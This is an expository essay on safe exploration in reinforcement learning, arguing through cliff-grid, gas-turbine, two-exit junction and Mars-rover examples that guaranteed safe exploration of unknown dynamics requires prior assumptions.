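# Why guaranteed safe exploration of unknown dynamics requires prior assumptions

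## What safe exploration means and what a guarantee has to cover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. It isn't told which actions are correct, but gradually shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, and without it the agent could never improve on its initial behaviour. Safe exploration is the problem of exploring when some mistakes are unacceptable, as with a gas turbine that can shake itself to pieces or a robot that breaks when it falls. The problem hardly arises in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. It arises when the agent has to learn on the real machine, or when nobody trusts the simulator to match it.

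### A grid with a cliff

A standard teaching example is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it loses one point for each move. If it steps over the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start.

The grid is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the model that most work on safe exploration uses. An MDP has a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions (the four moves) and, for each state *s* and action *a*, a probability distribution P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over next states *s*′. The environment's dynamics are the rule that gives the next state or its probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

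An agent explores one state-action pair at a time, meaning one action taken in one state. An agent that has moved right a hundred times in the top row of a grid has no data about moving right one row lower. Its experience is equally consistent with that move being harmless or deadly, unless the agent already knows something that links the two rows.

Many agents explore by choosing a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise taking the action that looks best so far. With ε at 0.1 and four moves to choose from, the agent accidentally steps down 2.5% of the time, so ten consecutive steps along the edge give it a 22% chance of falling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the results for two classic algorithms on this grid. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy regardless of what the agent does, and it learns the shortest route, right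 along the edge. The route is correct, but the agent keeps falling while it learns. SARSA estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random moves, and learns a path further from the edge.

Q-learning's final policy never falls off the cliff when run without random moves, so all the falls happen during learning. SARSA also falls during learning, because it learns to keep its distance from the cliff by going over it. Safe exploration is about these falls, and Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call it training-time safety in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Much of what is called safe reinforcement learning has a different aim. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that the common methods for optimising a policy under a safety constraint generally do not guarantee that the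 constraint holds throughout learning.

### Three things the agent may not know

An environment can be unknown in several ways. The agent may not know which squares are cliff. It may know that but not where its moves lead, for instance whether "right" on a sloping square carries it right or downhill. Or it may know every square a move can lead to but not how likely each one is. For example, it may know that a gust of wind sometimes pushes it one square down, but not how often.

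An agent exploring an unknown environment may not know the unsafe labels, the transition graph or the transition probabilities. An unsafe label marks a state, or an action in a state, as a failure in itself. The transition graph lists the possible next states for each state-action pair without their probabilities. Papers differ in which of these they give the agent in advance. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, give the agent the labels and leave the dynamics unknown. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it the transition graph and withhold only the probabilities, which leaves much less unknown.

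Whether the probabilities matter depends on the guarantee. If the agent must never fall, the labels and the graph are enough, because a one-in-a-million gust rules out a move just as a constant gale does. If the agent may fall with a probability of at most 1%, someone has to supply the probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

### Why the labels do not reveal the danger

If the two squares directly above the cliff in column six are now covered in ice, an agent on either one slides down one square, whatever move it chooses. The ten cliff squares are still the only ones labeled unsafe.

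An agent in the second row, column five, moves right onto the upper icy square. It has not failed yet, but on the next step it slides to the lower icy square, which also has no label, and on the step after that it goes over the edge. Its last real choice was the move onto the ice, two steps before the fall. The upper icy square is a trap, meaning a state that is not yet a failure but from which the agent can no longer avoid failure or permanent confinement. A walled pit with a flat floor would also be a trap, because an agent inside it would never fall but could never get out.

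States from which failure is unavoidable have several names. Eisele and colleagues call them unviable, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls them irrecoverable. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues gave an early definition in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which sorts states and actions by how close they come to damage. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that can lead to a fatal transition or a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*.

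On the icy grid, both icy squares are supercritical and the square to the left of the upper one is critical. Hans and colleagues also say that safe exploration is possible only if safe policies exist and exploration starts in a safe state. Taken literally, the second condition excludes the grid, because the cliff is one step to the right of the starting corner.

Their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, shows how hard a trap can be to detect. The state consists of a fuel level *f*, between 0 and 1, and a humming level *h* in the combustion chamber. At each step the agent can raise, keep or lower the fuel by 0.05. The humming then becomes 2*fh*, or *f*/5 if that is larger, so strong humming grows whenever the fuel stays above one half. The reward is 4*f*² − ((*h* − *f*/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 is fatal.

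A turbine at *f* = 0.9 and *h* = 3 can no longer be saved, even though the reward on arriving there is 2.92, far above the 1.166 that the optimal policy averages. If the agent cuts the fuel at every step, which is its fastest retreat, the humming still climbs to 5.1, 8.16 and 12.24, and the rewards fall to 1.92, 0.00 and −3.60. The third transition is fatal. Keeping or raising the fuel makes the humming worse, and at 12.24 or more no permitted fuel level brings the reward back above −1.

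An agent with a perfect model could foresee this by looking ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* adds the assumption that failure follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, which limits how far ahead the agent has to look. But looking ahead requires predicting where actions lead, and the agent is uncertain where an untried action leads.

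### What the promise covers

Suppose the agent on the grid has a 0.1% risk of falling at each step, given that it has survived so far. Although this risk is small for a single step, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is below 1%. To survive 1,000 steps with 99% probability, the agent would have to keep the risk to about 0.001% per step.

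Without the condition "given that it has survived so far", an agent could have a risk of exactly 0.1% at each step and still be certain to die. For example, it could pick one of the 1,000 steps at random in advance and jump off the cliff on that step.

A guarantee therefore has to say whether it covers each step or the whole run. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) makes the same distinction for robot control, noting that satisfying each constraint at each timestep with high probability does not mean that all of them hold at all times. Roderick and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent with a per-step guarantee is certain to take a dangerous action eventually if it runs forever. That is true if the risk at each step stays at some fixed level above zero. But a risk that starts at 0.1% and halves at every step adds up to no more than 0.2% over an unlimited run. A guarantee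 for an unlimited run is therefore possible, but the agent has to become more certain that its actions are safe, quickly enough to keep the total risk small.

Guarantees also differ in strength. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, and three broad types are enough here:

- A certain guarantee requires the probability of ever failing to be zero.
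- A high-probability guarantee requires the probability of failing at any point in the run to be at most some small δ.
- An expected-cost guarantee attaches a cost to unsafe events and requires the average total to stay below a limit.

Expected cost is popular because it has the same mathematical form as reward, which makes it easy to optimise. But it can hide how often an agent fails. Suppose an agent that falls off a cliff incurs one unit of cost for each step it spends at the bottom. One policy falls in 10% of runs and climbs out after one step. Another falls in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, although the first falls ten times as often.

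A strict enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues point out that this probability is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a limit of 0.01 on that number keeps the probability of a fall at or below 1%. A limit of one or more gives no protection against a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes constraints that hold only in expectation as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses.

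When the agent learns its model from data, a high-probability guarantee has to account for two sources of chance, the wind on the grid and the possibility that the agent's sample of the wind was misleading. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat these separately. With a stated confidence, their set of learned models contains the true one, and if it does, the probability of breaking the safety rule stays within a stated limit. With 95% confidence and a limit of 1%, the overall chance of a fall could still be almost 6%. Both the confidence and the limit also depend on the statistical assumptions being true.

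### Shields, and the model they start from

The most direct way to enforce such a promise is a shield, a component that blocks actions that could break a safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it either before the agent, where it lists the permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden choice. The shield works with any learning algorithm, and its protection holds from the first step, however slowly the agent learns. In their example, which also involves a cliff, a car heading for the edge has to brake long before it gets there, so the shield has to intervene while everything still looks normal.

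On the icy grid, the construction works backwards from the labels, starting by marking the ten cliff squares. It then repeatedly marks any square where every available action can lead to a marked square. The first pass adds the lower icy square and the second adds the upper one. A third adds nothing, because an agent in the top row above the ice can still move sideways. The shield then blocks every action that can lead to a marked square. An agent that starts outside the marked squares and obeys the shield never falls, and the shield blocks only the actions it must to guarantee this.

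Shields that tolerate a small risk are harder to build. Suppose two slippery squares each carry a 6% chance of a fall and the limit for the run is 10%. Crossing either one is acceptable, but crossing both carries an 11.6% risk, and a shield that judges each step in isolation will allow it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general no shield can both enforce a limit of this kind and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

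Both sorts of shield need a model before learning starts. Every backward pass over the grid used the list of squares each action can lead to. Without the knowledge that column six is icy, the passes would mark only the cliff squares, and the shield would let the agent move onto the ice. Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse abstraction of the dynamics, but it has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that existing shields typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which is seldom available in practice.

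A shield is computed from a model, and if the agent has to explore first to gather data for that model, nothing protects it during the exploration. Brorholt and colleagues reject this approach for real-world use for that reason.

To explore with a safety guarantee, an agent needs some knowledge that does not come from its own exploration. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) concludes that the ability to guarantee safe control inevitably depends on how much prior knowledge is available. Roderick and colleagues state that with no prior knowledge about safety, no guarantee is possible even for the first step. Researchers disagree mainly about what prior knowledge to supply. Hans and colleagues rely on a safe starting state and a backup policy that leads back to known states. The recovery-based shield of 2026 does not need a full model, but it assumes a backup controller, a region that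 the controller never leaves, and smooth dynamics.

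## Two environments that differ only in the untried action

A short proof shows that safety guarantees need prior knowledge. It compares two environments that match in everything the agent has seen and differ only in what happens when the agent tries a new action.

### Consistent sets and certified actions

A prior assumption is anything the agent receives before it acts that rules out some environments. It could be a map of the grid, a limit on how steep the ground can be, or an engineer's assurance that one corner is solid. The consistent set contains every environment that the prior assumptions and the data so far allow. Each observation removes the environments in which it could not have happened.

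Computer scientists who verify systems mathematically study this situation as a multiple-environment MDP, which is a list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different dynamics. Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. One of their examples is a set of treatment guidelines that has to work for two populations of patients, even when no doctor can tell which population a patient belongs to. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) give the rule for updating the set. If *J* is the current consistent set and the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in *s*′, the new set is

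{ *i* in *J* : P*ᵢ*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) > 0 },

where P*ᵢ* gives the transition probabilities in environment *i*. The update only ever removes environments, so the agent never has to reopen a possibility that it has excluded.

An action is certified if there is a single plan for continuing after it that is safe in every environment in the consistent set. The plan may depend on what the agent sees next, so "turn back if the ground is icy" counts as a single plan. But the agent must be able to follow it without knowing which environment it is in.

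An action is certified only if the same plan is safe in both environments. For example, a one-way corridor might lead to a junction where only the left exit is safe in one environment and only the right exit is safe in the other. Each environment has a safe exit, so the junction is not a trap in either. But entering the corridor is not certified, because no single plan is safe in both.

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the certified actions when the list of environments is finite. The method starts with the transitions that are possible in some environments but not in others, since observing one shrinks the consistent set. For each of these transitions, it checks whether the agent could stay safe from there on with the smaller set. It then merges the environments into one, in which anything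 that can happen in any of them can happen, and works backwards to mark the dangerous states, much as the shield did on the icy grid. The bound on the running time doubles with each added environment, so the method suits short lists.

### The proof

An agent is at a junction with two exits, left and right. It has tried neither, and it can't wait or go back. In environment A, left leads to solid ground where the agent can stay safely forever, and right leads over a cliff. In environment B, the outcomes are swapped. A and B are otherwise identical, and both fit everything the agent has seen.

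Let *p* be the probability that the agent goes left. Whether the agent chooses by tossing a coin, running a large neural network or simulating the junction for a week, *p* can depend only on the prior assumptions and the data. These are the same in A and B, so *p* is too.

The agent fails with probability 1 − *p* in A and with probability *p* in B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and no agent can bring its worst-case risk at this junction below 50%.

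An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches that limit. One that always goes left is certain to survive in A and to die in B. Raskin and Sankur give a similar pair of environments, in which a controller can reach its target with probability 0.5 in both only by randomising between two actions. Randomising raises the worst-case probability of success from 0 to at most 0.5.

The agent at the junction has the advantage of knowing that one of the two exits is safe. Without any prior assumptions, it could not rule out an environment in which both exits lead over the cliff, and there it would fail whatever the value of *p*.

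The agent has no harmless way to find out which environment it is in. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a puzzle with three environments and three possible guesses, in which each guess reaches the target in only one environment. An agent can still succeed every time, because it can first ask two questions without penalty, and the answers together identify the environment. At the junction, the agent has no such questions to ask and can tell A from B only by going through an exit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same difficulty in practice, where some mistakes must be avoided without a single training example, but the learning algorithms of the time found out about bad states only by visiting them.

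### More exits and more junctions

Now suppose the junction has *k* exits and exactly one is safe, which gives *k* possible environments, one for each safe exit. The agent's probabilities of choosing the exits add up to 1, so it chooses at least one of them with probability 1/*k* or less. In the environment where that exit is the safe one, the agent fails with probability at least 1 − 1/*k*. This minimum is 75% for four exits and 99% for a hundred.

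If the agent knows instead that only one of the *k* exits is fatal, the same reasoning gives a worst-case risk of at least 1/*k*, or 1% for a hundred exits. The unavoidable risk therefore depends on how common danger is among the untried actions. The agent cannot learn how common it is without trying the exits, so someone must supply that information beforehand.

An agent can keep searching after errors that do no lasting damage. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical study of an idealised agent for arbitrary environments, includes a puzzle in which one of *N* outputs is correct and the others earn nothing. Whatever order the agent tries them in, there is an environment in which its first *N* − 1 attempts are wrong. The agent still finds the answer, though it may take a long time, whereas at the cliff its first error would end the search.

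Real exploration also involves more than one choice. Suppose the agent has to pass *n* junctions in a row, each with one safe exit and one fatal exit, and the safe exit at one junction reveals nothing about the others. There are 2*ⁿ* possible environments. If one is drawn at random, each with equal probability, then whenever the agent reaches a junction alive, left is safe in exactly half of the environments consistent with what it has seen. So whatever it does, its average chance of survival halves at each junction, and its average chance of passing all of them is 1/2*ⁿ*. Its chance can't be above this average in every environment, so in at least one it is 1/2*ⁿ* or less. For ten junctions, that is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. This worst-case bound holds even if nature doesn't choose environments at random, because the random draw is used only to calculate the average.

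An agent that has passed nine junctions has learned nothing about the tenth. Suppose it went left each time and survived. Two of the 1,024 environments remain possible, and in both, left is the safe exit at the first nine junctions. At the tenth, left is safe in one and fatal in the other. The agent therefore faces the same problem as in the original proof. Its past success is a reason to go left again only if the junctions resemble each other, and it has no grounds for assuming that they do.

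If the agent knew that the same side was safe at every junction, only two environments would be consistent with its knowledge at the start. Its first choice would reveal which one it was in, and it could survive ten thousand junctions with probability 1/2. If it also knew the safe side of the first junction, it would survive them all.

### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version of the two-exit junction the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an earlier form of the problem, with a reward of 1 at each step in heaven and 0 in hell. Over *m* steps, the right first action earns a total reward of *m* and the wrong one earns 0, so no single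 agent does well in both environments.

Here the agent's goal is reward, so refusing to explore also has a downside. Plaut and colleagues explain that an unexplored action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) quantify this dilemma in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns zero, or commits to an existing policy. That policy works on familiar inputs but may do terrible damage on unfamiliar ones. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing. Liaw and Plaut consider two possible reward functions. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other, the reward for committing falls steadily as inputs become less familiar.

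Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rounds in which every input lies at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar ones, and let the reward fall by 1 per unit of distance. A single commitment earns −999 if the bad function is the true one, while an agent that never commits misses out on 1,000 if the good function is. If the two functions are equally likely, the average loss relative to the best possible choices is at least 499.5 for an agent that commits even once and 500 for one that never commits. Liaw and Plaut prove that in this situation no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They conclude that the agent must abstain every time because it has no safe way to explore.

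Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways out into three groups, according to whether they assume recoverable errors, prior knowledge or outside help.

Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Someone may reset it from time to time, or the environment may be communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that loses an Atari game can play again, so it has little reason to be careful. Some researchers make the same assumption less obviously, by judging the agent only on what it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent already in Hell counts as successful by that standard, because all its actions there are equally bad. These assumptions don't protect a gas turbine, because it has already failed once the first fatal transition occurs.

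Some methods rely on prior knowledge, giving the agent the exact safety constraint or a policy that is safe throughout. Others rely on outside help from a mentor who, when asked, shows the agent what the mentor would do in the current state. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor and prove that their agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

Their method needs prior assumptions in the sense used here, although they describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge. The agent trusts a mentor's advice, which rules out environments where that advice is fatal. They also assume that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, which rules out environments where neighbouring states have nothing in common.

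### How this differs from "no free lunch"

The junction argument resembles the best-known "no free lunch" theorem, which is about supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many targets (true rules for assigning labels) on which the first does better on unseen inputs as there are on which the second does better.

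*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with a person who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction algorithm gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one, so its average error over the eight histories is 1/2.

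If the bowls of oatmeal were junctions and a wrong prediction meant a fall, the same algorithm would survive only if it made no errors. It would still be right half the time on average, but it would survive in only one environment out of eight.

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all targets with equal weight, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold in every environment of the consistent set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing justifies the equal weights, and that choosing them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that all algorithms are equally good, but it does not affect the safety argument, because one bad environment breaks the guarantee however little weight it has. At the junction with two exits, for example, an agent that always goes left and one that tosses a coin both fail half the time when averaged over A and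 B. In the worst case, the first fails for certain and the second with probability 1/2.

The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) points out that at least two theorems share the name. The one in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David is closer to the safety argument because it shows that every learner has a bad case, a task on which it does badly but another learner would do well.

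Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more modest lesson from the theorems. Every algorithm that works from data alone has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some conclusions that do not follow from the data. But they argue that many standard algorithms also take a second input, a model that the user supplies. This model makes the bias explicit, and theorists can justify the algorithms relative to it. Similarly, a guarantee of safe exploration holds for the environments that the designer's assumptions allow, and the designer has to justify those assumptions.

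### What the agent can still do

The agent at the junction had to move. If it could also wait, and knew that waiting was safe, it could stay safe for ever by never choosing an exit. Waiting would then be an example of a safe seed, which is a set of state-action pairs that the agent knows from the start to be safe and within which it can remain for ever. The agent can move freely within the seed but loses its guarantee of safety if it leaves.

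Suppose that, whatever data the agent has collected, each untried state-action pair leads to failure in at least one environment consistent with that data. Then the agent can never certify an untried action as safe. If it must never fail, it can only use the pairs in its safe seed. Without a safe seed, it has no guarantee even for its first action.

In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) reach the same starting point for environments without randomness. They write that safe exploration is impossible without further assumptions about the dynamics, because the agent cannot take any action from its initial state. They also prove that repeating actions whose results the agent already knows never enlarges the set of states it knows to be safe. In an environment with wind or other randomness,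 the agent learns how likely an action's familiar outcomes are by repeating it, but it learns nothing about an untried action unless some assumption connects the two actions.

An agent that leaves its safe seed may come to no harm, as when it goes left in environment A, but nobody who knows only that the environment is A or B can guarantee this in advance. A guarantee for an untried action becomes possible once an assumption rules out every environment in which that action is fatal. For example, a limit on how far the ground can drop between neighbouring squares could do this for a move onto a square next to familiar, level ground.

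### Do real environments work against the agent?

Environments A and B are both fixed before the agent arrives, and neither responds to its plans. The proof therefore does not depend on cliffs moving to wherever the agent is about to step. The worst case matters because the designer does not know which of the two environments the agent will face.

Going left may be an acceptable risk if A is far more likely than B. If A has a probability of 99%, for example, the risk is only 1%. But the 99% is a prior assumption. It could not have come from the agent's data, which fit A and B equally well. If the true probability is 60%, the risk is 40%. The next section covers agents that hold such beliefs about their environment and update them.

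Wolpert (2020) makes a related point about his own theorems in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Critics often observe that real-world problems are not uniformly distributed. He agrees that they need not be, but replies that choosing an algorithm requires knowing how the distribution is uneven.

The objection is right that real environments have a lot of structure, and that a little knowledge of it can help an agent a great deal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A tiny amount of prior knowledge is enough to show which is safer, but an agent without that knowledge can't tell which of the two untried actions is safer.

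### Does a small permitted risk help?

The argument also applies to high-probability guarantees, which permit a small risk δ. An agent that has to choose an exit faces a worst-case risk of at least 50%, so no guarantee with δ below one half can hold.

If the agent may also wait, a small δ lets it explore only rarely. Let *q*₁ be the probability that it eventually leaves by the left exit, and *q*₂ the probability that it eventually leaves by the right. Waiting reveals nothing, so these probabilities are the same in A and B. The agent fails with probability *q*₂ in A and *q*₁ in B. Both must be at most δ, so the agent leaves with probability at most 2δ. If δ is 1%, it has to wait forever in at least 98% of runs. If the consistent set also includes an environment in which both exits are fatal, that minimum rises to 99%.

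A small permitted risk is much more useful when the agent can collect informative data without danger. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game played with a 52-card deck that has one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and then has to name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1. In a second version, the deck has an extra copy of one card instead, and the player has to name that card. The player can bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as they want by looking enough times and naming the card that came up most often, but it never reaches 1 because a misleading run of cards is always possible.

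In the duplicate-card game, then, a guarantee can hold with high probability but not with certainty, because looking is harmless and the duplicated card turns up twice as often as any other. At the junction, every observation the agent can make before it leaves is as likely in A as in B, so no number of observations can help it tell them apart. Wolpert's 1996 paper contains a parallel warning about supervised learning. Even if a learner of limited flexibility achieves a low error rate on a large training set, it does not follow that its error rate on unseen inputs will be low with high probability.

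Published high-probability guarantees rest on assumptions that rule out pairs like A and B. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent keeps a set of plausible models. It follows its learning policy only while a pessimistic estimate of the total cost stays below a limit, and otherwise switches to a prior policy. The theorem guarantees safety in every episode with probability 1 − δ if four assumptions hold and the set of models is well calibrated, which roughly means that it contains the true dynamics with the required confidence. The proof takes the worst case over the set, so it resembles a check for certified actions.

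*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the agent violates no constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof splits this failure probability δ equally between an initial estimation phase and everything after it. The agent runs only a single safe policy during the estimation phase, so the first δ/2 covers the chance of a poor estimate, not of a constraint violation during that phase. In both papers, δ is the risk that remains when the assumptions are true and does not include the chance that they are false.

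## A Mars rover that can drive down slopes it cannot climb

A rover on the rim of a crater can roll to the bottom without damage, but if the walls are too steep it will never get out. The crater floor is a trap, like the walled pit in the first section, but it has no unsafe label, since the rover arrives undamaged. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) presents an exploration method for such environments. The agent has a belief that assigns a probability to each possible terrain, and it explores only where it is likely enough to be able to return.

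The simulated rover has the limits of the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover that can stand on a 45-degree slope without tipping over but slips when climbing anything steeper than 5 degrees. On a map of squares 20 metres wide, it can descend up to 20 metres to the next square but climb only 1.75 metres. Operators on Earth cannot stop it in time, because the communication delay is 16.6 minutes, long enough for the rover to cross a whole square.

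### Environments that forgive mistakes

In a communicating environment, where some policy leads from any state to any other, a mistake only wastes time, but in other environments it can lose the agent everything it would have earned later. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points per trip but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. The direct route averages more per trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it earns an average of only 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

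Moldovan and Abbeel, like several other papers on safe exploration, call communicating environments "ergodic". The textbook definition that Baumann and colleagues quote is stricter, because it requires that under every fixed rule for choosing actions, the agent ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts. A flat field on which a rover can drive or wait is communicating, but it is not ergodic in this sense, because a rover that always waits stays where it started.

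Standard exploration methods depend on mistakes being reversible. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts by assuming that every action earns the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues. The agent follows the best plan under these assumptions, and replaces them with observed frequencies for each action it has tried often enough. Untried actions therefore always look attractive, so a rover that runs R-MAX will drive into a crater because it has not been there before.

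R-MAX provably comes close to the best achievable average reward within a reasonable number of steps. But Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy's value from its worst starting state. If the environment contains a pit where the reward is zero forever, every policy has a value of zero, so an agent that falls in still meets the standard. Their defense of this choice, which resembles the junction proof, is that a learner without prior knowledge cannot guess which first action avoids a bad state. They add that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other.

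Other methods require a communicating environment. The guarantee for UCRL, another optimistic algorithm, depends on the environment's diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, taking the quickest route. One inescapable pit makes the diameter infinite. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, present an algorithm that they describe as needing no prior knowledge, but it still assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from any state it can reach. This allows for a plateau that the rover can never climb, since the assumption covers only reachable states, but it excludes the crater.

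Fruit and colleagues point out that resets satisfy their assumption, because someone puts the agent back at the start. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured what happens without resets. In one simulation, an agent has to steer past a sink that pulls harder than the agent can push. Without resets, a standard learner got trapped in 63% of test runs with the sink's size setting at a quarter of its maximum, and in 93% at the maximum. The rate stayed near zero for learners with resets, and also for learners without resets when the sink kept its size and position but pulled weakly enough to escape. This shows that irreversibility, not the obstacle itself, caused the failures.

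### Keeping a way home

Most physical systems can break or get stuck, so Moldovan and Abbeel ask for something weaker than a communicating environment. They require the agent to keep its own way home open with a chosen probability δ. The agent leaves home on an exploration policy, and at a random time someone recalls it. Let *x* be the state it is in at that moment. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

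E_β[ Pr(the agent gets home from *x*) ] ≥ δ.

Here β is the belief, and E_β is an average over terrains, weighted by their probability under β. The probability inside the average accounts for chance events on the way out and back. Earlier sections used δ for a small permitted risk, but here it is the probability of success, so 0.98 is a strict requirement. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly follows a δ-safe policy if it can land safely with probability δ when the experimenters end the session.

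At δ = 1, the requirement closely resembles the one for a certified action. One plan must work in every environment except a set with zero probability under the belief. The later method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires the agent to be able to return.

A weakness of the definition is that it averages over the recall time. In the simplest version, the recall comes with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 1%, a policy that explores without risk for 390 steps and then drives into a crater still counts as 0.98-safe, because the recall comes before the crater in just over 98% of cases.

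The guarantee also applies to each plan separately. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current square as home. At δ = 1 this is harmless, because a rover that can always get back to its previous square can retrace its whole journey. At δ = 0.98 the risks can add up. If 35 plans in a row each carried the full 2% risk, the rover would have less than a 50% chance of returning to its starting square.

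### Three simpler definitions that fail

A list of safe squares and moves would be simpler but is not always enough, because whether a move is acceptable can depend on how often the rover makes it. Suppose a ledge holds the rover 90% of the time and otherwise drops it into a pit. With δ at 0.8, the rover may cross the ledge twice, because its probability of surviving both crossings is 81%, but not three times, because the probability would fall to 73%. Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point with a small MDP in which a safe policy and one that is certain to end in a sink pass through the same state. A list is enough if the agent knows the dynamics and may take no risk, as with the shield on the icy grid.

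Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires one return policy for all possible terrains. Requiring only that each terrain contain some way home is not enough because, as in the one-way corridor of the previous section, the agent may not know which route is right. In their counterexample, the agent considers two environments equally likely. Once it has left home, the way back leads through state U in one and state L in the other.

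A third idea, averaging the possible environments into a single model and checking safety there, can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the rover is at the foot of a slope it must climb to get home. The slope is either firm, and every attempt succeeds, or loose, and every attempt fails, and the two are equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 50%, so at least one of ten attempts almost certainly succeeds. In reality every attempt has the same outcome, so the rover gets home with probability 50% however often it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise earlier methods, including the one that Hans and colleagues tested on the gas turbine, for relying on a best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring how uncertain it is.

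### Why an exact check is hard

Checking whether a trip is δ-safe can take an enormous amount of computation. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof uses one of these puzzles, called 3SAT. It has a set of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names positions for three switches and holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

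In the rover's version of this puzzle, each condition becomes a row of three stepping stones, and the rover must cross every row to get home. It can move on from a stone only if the corresponding switch is in the right position, and the same switch may control stones in several rows. The rover does not know the switch settings. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination of settings leaves a usable stone in every row, which happens exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 50 switches, there are about a million billion possible terrains.

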